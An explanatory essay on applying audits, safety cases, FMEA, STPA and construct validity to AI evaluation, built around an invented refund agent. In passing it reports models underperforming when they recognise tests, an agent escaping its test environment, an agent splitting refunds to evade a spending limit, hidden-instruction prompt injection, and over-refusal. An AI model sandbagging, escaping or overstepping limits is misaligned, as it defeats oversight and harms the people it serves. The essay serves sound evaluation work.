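# Borrowing audit methods from safety engineering and the social sciences to evaluate AI systems

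## What is borrowed, and what the methods assume

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about what it can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually an average, such as the share of questions a model got right. Two older fields have long dealt with questions that such an average doesn't answer. Safety engineers have to decide whether a reactor or an aircraft may operate, even though the accidents they fear are too rare to provide much data. Social scientists measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as prejudice or trust. AI evaluators now borrow methods from both fields. They also borrow vocabulary, which causes confusion because "audit" already had at least three meanings.

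### Three meanings of "audit"

In its oldest sense, an audit is an inspection in which an independent examiner checks an organisation's conduct or a product against a standard written beforehand, and reports whether it complies. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word to the Latin for "a hearing", after the Roman practice of examining accounts aloud. The modern form dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an AI audit in nearly the same way, as a systematic and independent evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. A dangerous system can pass such an audit if the standard is weak.

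A safety audit checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law in practice, to keep the risk of a major accident as low as possible. Auditors use checklists and interviews as well as technical records. They look beyond the machine because, as Mökander explains, most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling, and relatively few from a broken part. An AI company with a well-tested model could still do badly in a safety audit, for instance because nobody reads the alerts from its monitoring software.

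In the social sciences, an audit is a study in which a researcher sends test cases to a decision-maker, varies one characteristic at random, and compares how the decision-maker treats them. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), government economists developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, putting white-sounding names on some and black-sounding names on other, similar ones. The résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. This kind of audit needs no written standard or cooperation from the employer, but the employer must believe the résumés are real.

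These differences matter when a vendor advertises an "audited" hiring tool, because a buyer cannot tell from that word alone what evidence exists. The vendor may mean that an accountancy firm checked the tool's paperwork against a regulation, that somebody reviewed the company's safety procedures, or that outsiders sent in paired applications and counted the rejections. Auditors' motives also differ. Commercial auditors, in Mökander's account, aim to produce comfort, while researchers who run audit studies have often set out to expose an injustice.

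### Safety engineering and the safety case

Safety engineering became a discipline around the Second World War, after military operators noticed that many of their losses came from avoidable flaws in design and in how people and machines worked together, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) recount in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The field's basic term is hazard, which means a potential source of harm. Fuel lines that run close to a very hot pipe are a hazard even when nothing leaks. Engineers distinguish hazard from risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

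A fire at Britain's Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the rules, under which only the state's atomic energy authority could run a reactor on an unlicensed site. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to the nuclear industry in 1965.

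A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of an oil platform might claim that detectors will catch a gas leak before it can ignite, and support the claim with the detectors' test records and an explanation of why the tests resemble conditions at sea. A British nuclear licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was to make operators submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018).

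This rests on goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has reached it. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the operator shows that it has met technical requirements written by the regulator. Much of the appeal of goal-based regulation for AI is that it suits a technology that changes faster than rulebooks do.

The evidence for safety cases is weaker than their reputation suggests, though. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed practice in six British industries and found that evidence of how well safety cases work was still lacking. There have also been notorious failures. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, describes in *Zen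 and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* how a safety case finished the year before the fire had missed the danger and declared the aircraft safe. He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

### Measuring what nobody can see

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things like ideology, democracy and media bias. Each of these is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. To measure a country's democracy, for example, a political scientist can record whether opposition parties may stand for election and whether losing governments leave office. Measurement theory covers how to make such inferences soundly, and the literature on testing them goes back at least to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue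 in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI evaluators face the same task, because the concepts they want to measure are often just as abstract and contested.

Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. For example, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a test for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, must distinguish giving in from politeness. An evaluator who counted agreeable phrases would wrongly give a courteous, truthful model a high sycophancy score, even with an accurate count.

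Engineers and social scientists mean different things by "reliability," and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Engineers mean operational reliability, which is how dependably a system does its job over a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft, which people trust because it flies repeatedly, within tolerances, in all sorts of weather. Social scientists mean measurement reliability, which is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or when different raters use it, as when two teachers give the same essay the same grade. A consistent measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning.

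Operational reliability and measurement reliability are easy to confuse when evaluating AI. Suppose a model scores 80 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday. The model may have behaved differently (operational reliability), or the automated grader may have marked the same behaviour more harshly (measurement reliability). An evaluator can tell these apart by re-grading Monday's answers on Tuesday, but not by only rerunning the whole test, because then both the answers and the grading can change.

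### What a benchmark average leaves open

Rare failures are the simplest problem. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations has about a 95% chance of missing it, while a company that handles 10,000 conversations a day should expect one such mistake daily. If the mistake does appear in the test, it counts in the average as one wrong answer among 500, the same as a misspelt name.

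An average benchmark score is also a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of language models that researchers tuned to sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more dependable versions.

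Bengio and colleagues note that models can use shortcuts to reach the right answers on multiple-choice benchmarks, which inflates their scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that evaluators cannot predict the size of the gap from a result in one format. Scores that vary this much with the wording of the test depend at least partly on the test itself, and not only on the model.

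Collecting more data alone does not fix this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations of deployed systems go wrong when people use observations gathered for one purpose as evidence for a different claim, even if every number is accurate.

### An invented example: the refund agent

An invented example will make the methods easier to compare. An online shop runs a customer-service agent on a language model rented from an AI developer. Customers type their complaints into a chat window. The agent can look up an order, check the complaint against the shop's written refund policy, and issue a refund without asking staff.

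The hazard here is the agent's power to pay out money based on what a stranger tells it. The agent can cause harm by paying a fraudster or by turning away a customer whom the shop owes money. Its operational reliability could be the share of conversations it handles correctly in an ordinary month. The shop estimates that share by having reviewers read a sample of conversations, and measurement reliability is how often two reviewers reach the same verdict on the same conversation. "Treats customers fairly" is a construct, and a low refund total does not show that the agent does so, even if the refund log the shop keeps for its accountant is flawless. The total could also be low because the agent is wrongly refusing people.

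### Five questions for a borrowed method

Proposals to use safety cases for AI tend to lean on their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues answer that the record counts only if the techniques that earned it come along too. They find AI safety cases that start from tests on a finished model, whereas an aerospace engineer builds the argument up from the first design decisions. The point extends to any borrowed method. A questionnaire or an endurance test worked in its original field because certain things were true there, and five of those things are doubtful for AI:

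1. Is the system fixed while evaluators test it?
2. Is its use known in advance?
3. Are its failures independent of one another?
4. Does the instrument mean the same for a model as for a person?
5. Can the system react to the test?

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, offer the most systematic support for asking the first three questions. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. They inferred this from how agents work and did not test it by experiment, so it gives evaluators a reason to check each case but does not show that the methods fail. They also think evaluators can still support narrower claims when they cannot support broad ones. So a "no" to any of the first four questions, or a "yes" to the fifth, usually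 means that an evaluator must repair the method or claim less.

Engineers can normally assume that the machine they tested is the machine in service, unless someone declares a modification. That assumption fails for an agent with a memory, because what it has stored affects its behavior even when no one has declared a change. The invented refund agent might start handling requests badly after a week of unusual complaints. The developer might also update the rented model overnight. In either case, last month's tests were run on a somewhat different system.

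Knowing the use in advance means knowing the operating profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Engineers choose test conditions to match it. This is hard for agents because they fetch some of their own inputs while they work, and Richard and colleagues add that retrieved text can act as an instruction as well as information. One way to address this is to simulate deployment, forecast how often a model will misbehave, and compare the forecast with what users encounter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this and finds that systems that use tools are the hardest case, because a faithful simulation may have to rebuild outside records that keep changing. The refund agent's order database is one such record, since it changes with every refund.

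The assumption of independence has the largest effect on the numbers. If two safeguards each miss one bad refund in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. If the shop checks the refund agent with a second copy of the same model, a story that fools the first copy may also fool the second, and the true figure could be close to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models may share weaknesses, so buying the checker from another developer helps less than it might seem to. Failures also cluster over time. Once a customer posts a successful trick online, hundreds of people can use it in an afternoon, so a calculation that treats each conversation as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

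Tests designed for people rely on facts about people. For example, an examiner need not check whether someone who can answer expert science questions can also count the objects in a photograph, because they almost certainly can. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading AI systems could answer such questions but struggled with counting objects in an image. Questionnaires are also prone to response bias, where a model favours one end of a scale regardless of the question. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and moving from human respondents to a language model is a very large change of context.

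Engineers have rarely had to worry about a system reacting to the test, since a steel beam bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Social scientists know the problem well, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés had to look genuine. AI models, like the employers who received those résumés, can now react to being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, known as test recognition, and that some have underperformed during evaluations in experiments. If the refund agent can tell a reviewer's made-up complaint from a real one, even a perfect test record may show only how it handles reviewers' complaints.

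## Listing the ways a system can cause harm

Before testing the refund agent, someone has to decide what the tests should look for. A tester who thinks only of fraud will write many fraudulent complaints and may never check whether the agent turns away honest customers. Hazard analysis means systematically listing in advance how a system could cause harm. Engineers start it early, while the design is still easy to change. They use the list to choose tests and safeguards and, later, to decide which dangers a safety case must address.

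Researchers have mostly tried two methods on AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and works forward to the harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to whoever or whatever should have prevented it.

### FMEA: how each function can fail

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, according to *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). A team lists the system's functions, or the steps of a process, and then the ways each one can go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the cause and the signal that could alert someone to it. Hospitals also use FMEA, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* recommends that a multidisciplinary team draw the process as a flowchart.

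A team can look for failure modes by asking, as Rismani and colleagues did, whether a function might be lost, work only partly, go too far or do something unintended. One function of the invented refund agent is to check a complaint against the refund policy. The agent might pay without checking, check the date of purchase but not the condition of the item, reject valid claims, or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a message.

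The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. The detection scale is easy to misread because a 10 goes to the failure that people are least likely to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first. Here is one row for the refund agent and a second for comparison, both with invented scores.

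| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection signal | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the complaint against the policy | Agent obeys a hidden instruction and refunds hundreds of orders | Agent treats a customer's text as a command | Shop loses a month's profit | Jump in refunds per hour | 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 |
| Work out the amount | Agent refunds a delivery charge that the policy excludes | Ambiguous wording in the policy | Shop loses a few pounds | Weekly check of a sample | 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 |

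The hidden instruction and the delivery charge tie at 90, although the first could do the shop serious harm and the second costs little. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. As Quality Digest explains, even addition requires equal distances between neighbouring values, and ranks don't have them. A team could relabel severity ranks 9 and 10 as 20 and 30 without changing their order. The hidden instruction would then score 20 × 2 × 5 = 200, while the delivery charge would stay at 90. Ties are also common, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products.

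According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's page, the handbook of the car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaces the product of the three ratings with a table in which teams look them up together, so that multiplication cannot hide a high severity. A small team could instead review every failure with a severity rating of 8 or more, whatever its other ratings. It should also treat the occurrence rating as a guess until testing or real use supplies a failure rate.

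### STPA: who controls what

Some accidents happen even though nothing has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA to catch unsafe interactions like this one as well as broken parts.

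The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid, such as injury, lost money or a leak of private data. Next come the hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than everyday safety work does. Each must be a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and one that the designers can do something about. "The database fails" doesn't qualify, because it names a component and a cause. For the invented refund agent, together with the staff and software around it, a first list might be:

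- H1: The refund service pays money that the policy does not allow.
- H2: The refund service withholds money that the shop owes a customer.
- H3: The refund service reveals a customer's order details to someone else.
- H4: The refund service treats customers with equivalent claims differently because of who they are.
- H5: The refund service keeps making decisions after staff have learned that it is faulty.

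Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. H5, for example, becomes the rule that the service must stop deciding claims once staff know of a fault.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and systems direct which others. In the shop, the manager sets the refund policy and a spending limit, support staff can pause the agent, and the agent orders the payment system to pay. Downward arrows show these commands, and upward arrows show the feedback each controller receives. If the manager's only feedback is a weekly refund total, the diagram has no arrow for reports of wrongly refused customers, so H2 could continue for months. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make such flaws obvious.

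In the third step the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. This is the row for the agent's most important command:

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Agent does not issue a refund when the item arrived broken (H2) | Agent issues a refund when the returns desk has already refunded the order (H1) | Agent issues a refund before the fraud check has finished (H1) | Does not apply, because a payment is a single event |

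Each entry is an unsafe control action with five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. The context matters most, because issuing refunds is the agent's job and is unsafe only in certain circumstances.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. In the double refund, the returns desk pays a customer at noon, but the order database updates only at midnight, so that afternoon the agent finds no record of the refund and pays again. The agent has followed the policy, the desk has followed its procedure, and the database has updated on schedule. An FMEA team could also catch this, but only if someone thought to list an out-of-date record as a failure even though the database meets its specification.

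### What happened when researchers tried them on AI

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using the example of a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then about ten minutes discussing it. Participants welcomed the structure, but they noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. They also found scoring difficult, and one researcher said that you could not know whether a future risk was 10% or 90% likely. Several expected STPA to require more training, and a product manager thought both methods were very far from the engineering culture at AI companies. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, so their first impressions are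 better evidence about obstacles to adoption than about whether the methods find real hazards.

The 2023 study comes closer to a trial of the two methods, FMEA and STPA. Rismani and colleagues applied them to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They then looked at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with safety filters in a product, and a filmmaker's use of that product. The lead author did one FMEA and one STPA for each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

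The three FMEAs produced 47 failure modes (22, 14 and 11), and the three STPAs produced 47 unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9). With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words and words used by particular social groups, which could leave artists from those groups with a worse tool. With STPA, they also found problems between teams, such as the possibility that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

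This was a small proof of concept, though. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over into another. The researchers also did not establish how many of the predicted failures occur, which they admit is hard for events that have not happened yet.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, make a much stronger claim for it. They report that in many comparisons it found everything the older methods found and more, at a much lower cost. The evidence from AI systems does not yet support the claim about cost. The two methods took about the same time in the text-to-image study, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main limit on wider use of STPA.

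### A ready-made table of AI failures

A team that sits down to an FMEA of an AI agent need not start from a blank page. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI and sort failures into four levels:

1. At the technical component level, a part such as the model or a data source gives a bad output. The refund agent might misread the date of an order.
2. At the operational loop level, the agent's cycle of acting and checking goes wrong, even if each output looks plausible. A payment might time out, and the agent might retry it and pay twice.
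3. At the agentic conduct level, the agent does something it has no authority to do. It might get around its spending limit by splitting a large refund in two.
4. At the network and governance level, the fault lies in how several agents, or the people overseeing them, work together. A second agent that reviews refunds might see only the first agent's summary and approve everything.

One incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity test in which an agent finds a way out of its closed environment, continues past the intended boundary and affects real systems, while the people running the test supervise it too weakly.

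Their table lists twelve failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls. These six are the most relevant to an agent that handles money:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions drift away from those in the tests | 1 | New users, policies or documents | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitor for drift and re-test |
| A tool or outside service fails | 1–2 | Timeouts, changed interfaces | Bursts of tool errors, longer runs | Health checks, automatic cut-offs |
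| False or outdated memories persist | 2 | No rules for removing or reconciling stored information | The same unsupported statement keeps returning | Filter what the agent stores |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Too many permissions, mistaken target | Attempts to act outside the task | Minimal permissions, independent approval, a way to undo actions |
| Traps set by an adversary | 2–4 | Hidden instructions, poisoned documents | Content of doubtful origin | Isolation, checks on sources |
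| Information lost between agents | 4 | Repeated summarising | Key facts missing after a handover | Fewer handovers, with extracts from the source |

The other six are sensitivity to small changes in wording, overconfidence, unsupported statements, unsound reasoning, harmful group behaviour among agents, and escape from a test environment. The paper's case studies test statistical models of failure data, so they don't show whether teams that use the table find more failures than teams that don't. For now, the table is best used as a checklist that a team applies to each function after writing its own list.

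### Which method copes better with AI

FMEA depends on a list of functions, and nobody can write a complete one for a general-purpose model. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that the boundaries between functions disappear inside a large model. STPA works better here because the analyst starts from a short list of losses, but the analyst still has to set a boundary for the analysis. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to an infection warning system for premature babies, an insulin controller and text-to-image tools. For the image tools, they found that "use of the demo" was too vague to show who could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard for a video.

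The refund agent is an easier case because it can only look up orders and issue refunds, and a team can work through both actions with either method. Customers can still talk to it about anything, and what it might say remains open-ended.

A second difficulty is that people often disagree about what counts as a failure. If the agent refunds a loyal customer whose claim is one day late, the manager may consider it an error or good service, and an FMEA team cannot score the event until somebody decides. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. They would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. An STPA analyst can begin without defining failure, but the same disagreement tends to return when people decide which losses matter. Once a team agrees on a definition, FMEA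 is more practical than STPA for daily monitoring, because the team has already written down a detection signal for every failure.

STPA's advantage is clearest for social harms that occur while every component works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients incur lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. An FMEA team that defined the model's function as predicting costs might have found nothing wrong, whereas an STPA team that had listed "sick patients go without care" as a loss would have had reason to question using costs at all.

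That advantage depends on somebody listing the loss. Rismani and colleagues concede that analysts can leave social harms out of an STPA, although an explicit list of losses lets other people see the omission and object. FMEA can also reveal social harms. In the text-to-image study, 12 of the 22 failure modes in training data preparation had clear social or ethical implications.

For a new AI product, it makes sense to begin with STPA while the design can still change, and to add an FMEA once the functions and their order are settled. Rismani and colleagues also recommend starting with STPA, because the way a system's parts interact is usually harder to change than the parts themselves.

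### When to stop listing

No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas describe their list of four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but an analyst using it can still overlook a context in which an ordinary command becomes dangerous. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios behind unsafe control actions, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

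A team can at least finish the procedure, which in an FMEA means trying all four prompts on every function. In an STPA, it means trying all four types of unsafe control action on every command and tracing each one found to a hazard. If an unsafe control action leads to no hazard on the list, a hazard is missing. Suppose a customer of the invented shop reports a damaged heater cable, and the agent approves a replacement but tells the customer to keep using the old heater until it arrives. None of the five hazards covers this, so the shop needs a sixth: the refund service leaves a customer using a dangerous product. A list can also grow too long to review. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping system-level hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, and the detail can go into the later steps.

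The next check is to have several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, each do the analysis and compare their lists, as Rismani and colleagues suggest. It is reasonable to stop when a new analyst's additions no longer change any test or safeguard. A language model can serve as one more analyst, but its work needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis and finds hazards in them, such as a doctored system description that steers the analysis or a report released with unresolved errors.

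Even a good list of hazards goes out of date as the system and its use change. In their three cases, Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found losses that could arise when an update, retraining or wider use outpaced the existing safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI and addresses this concern with the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed what the deployed model can actually do. The shop should therefore review its list whenever the developer updates the rented model, the manager changes the refund policy, or somebody gives the agent a new tool. For example, if the agent gains the power to change delivery addresses, a thief could use it to redirect other people's parcels, which none of the shop's six hazards covers.

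## Turning a vague quality into something measurable

Some hazards on the invented shop's list are easy to count, such as refunds that broke the policy. Unequal treatment of customers is harder, because the shop must first decide which differences in treatment it means. Evaluators face the same difficulty with any construct, including safety and reasoning. If they skip that decision, they still get a number, but nobody can be sure what it describes.

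### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The framework separates four levels that evaluators often conflate. The table shows each level for the invented shop, whose manager has asked whether the refund agent is biased.

| Level | What it contains | The invented shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | "Bias" could mean refusing more claims from some groups, demanding more proof from them, or talking down to them |
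| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, with the observable signs that count | A message is demeaning if it treats a customer as less capable or less honest because of age, disability or nationality. The signs are doubting that the customer can manage an ordinary task, and giving the customer's group as a reason to doubt the claim |
| Measurement instrument | The tools and procedures that produce values | A rating guide with examples and counterexamples, two graders who read every transcript, and a rule that one sign is enough for a flag |
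| Measurements | The values themselves | The number of flagged transcripts among 1,000 from last month |

Most of the meaning is lost between the first level and the second. This shop has chosen to measure demeaning messages, so its count cannot show whether the agent refuses more valid claims from older customers. This is reasonable if the shop reports the result as "demeaning messages" and measures unequal decisions separately. But the manager would mislead customers by telling them that the agent has passed a bias test.

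Writing the definition down before building anything also lets more people argue about it. A customer who could not easily criticise grading software can still say that a definition leaves something out. Wallach and colleagues give the example of calling disabled people "inspirational", which a team might not think of as demeaning until somebody with a disability objected. But if a bug drops one of the signs from the total, an engineer can fix it without reopening the debate about the definition.

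AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. According to Wallach and colleagues, crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Two workers following the same instructions could therefore apply different definitions.

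### How well benchmark papers define their subject

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of gap in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results. Of the papers, 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a model's small lead was due to chance.

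The choice of tasks was also a problem. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many reused questions written for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score on the exam does not predict how it will do with larger, more awkward numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement after correcting for chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers papers only up to 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

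Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure only that phenomenon.
3. Choose tasks that represent it.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim of validity.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of math problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong by multiplying incorrectly. A benchmark could avoid this by accepting the answer as an expression, such as 12 × 37, and having the scoring software calculate it. Models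 also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which probably means that contamination has inflated some GSM8K scores.

### Comparing a measure with other measures

There are no known correct values against which to check a measure of bias. In such cases, social scientists check whether the measure relates to other measures as it should. Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure gives similar results to other, already validated measures of the same or a similar concept. Discriminant validity is the extent to which its results differ from those of measures of different concepts.

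The invented shop could test convergent validity by training a classifier to find the same two signs of demeaning messages and comparing its flags with the graders'. To test discriminant validity, it could ask the graders to mark rude messages as well. Some overlap is natural, since demeaning messages are often rude. But if the graders marked almost the same messages as demeaning and as rude, they would probably be reacting to rudeness and would miss a message that was polite but patronising.

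Wallach and colleagues describe five other sources of evidence. One is whether the measurements confirm what people already know, such as that demeaning messages should draw more complaints. Another is what happens when somebody acts on the measurements. If the shop blocked every message its classifier flagged, it might also block helpful replies to customers who had asked about a disability.

Measuring two different things with the same method can make the results look alike. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring several concepts with several methods and comparing all the results. Suppose the shop measures both demeaning and rude messages, once with human graders and once with an automated grader. The human and automated flags for demeaning messages should agree more closely than the automated grader's flags for demeaning and rude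 messages do. If they don't, the results depend more on the grader than on the concept.

### What 56 benchmarks appear to measure

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias. The original papers often described loosely what their benchmarks measured, so the researchers grouped similar benchmarks under shared labels. They then set aside eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, four because the leading models scored too close to the middling ones and four because the answer format distorted the results.

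They calculated a Spearman correlation for each pair of the remaining 48. This compares two rankings of the same models, and is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. On average, correlations were 0.29 higher within a capability label than within a safety label. A buyer who chose the least biased model on one benchmark might therefore find it near the bottom of another bias benchmark.

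The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem and did not separate one concept from another. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, and only summarization was distinct from the other capabilities. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also tracked capability slightly more closely than they tracked other safety concepts, by an average of 0.04.

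The method can pick out distinct concepts when they exist. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that refuse harmless requests, which ordinary refusal benchmarks cannot detect. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between scores on the two kinds of benchmark, so models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

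They next tested Campbell and Fiske's worry about shared methods, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They sorted these by scoring format: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that a language model grades. Then they ran a regression to see whether two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when they shared a format or when they shared a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058, so sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

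The bias benchmarks showed the same pattern. One benchmark's rankings on gender questions were more like its rankings on race questions than like another benchmark's rankings on gender questions.

BBQ is a bias benchmark made of questions about socially loaded situations. In one, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that the share of BBQ questions a model gets right correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This result matters especially to people who read companies' safety reports.

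This finding is not about BBQ's separate bias score, but companies report accuracy more often. In Desai and colleagues' list of recent releases, BBQ is the only bias benchmark given for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a new model is more accurate on BBQ than the last one, the improvement may come from better reasoning, with no change in prejudice.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Measures of a concept with many sides can correlate weakly even when each one is sound. Doctors rate newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. Similarly, a model might never insult anyone and still give some groups worse advice, so benchmarks for insults and for advice could both be accurate and still give it different scores.

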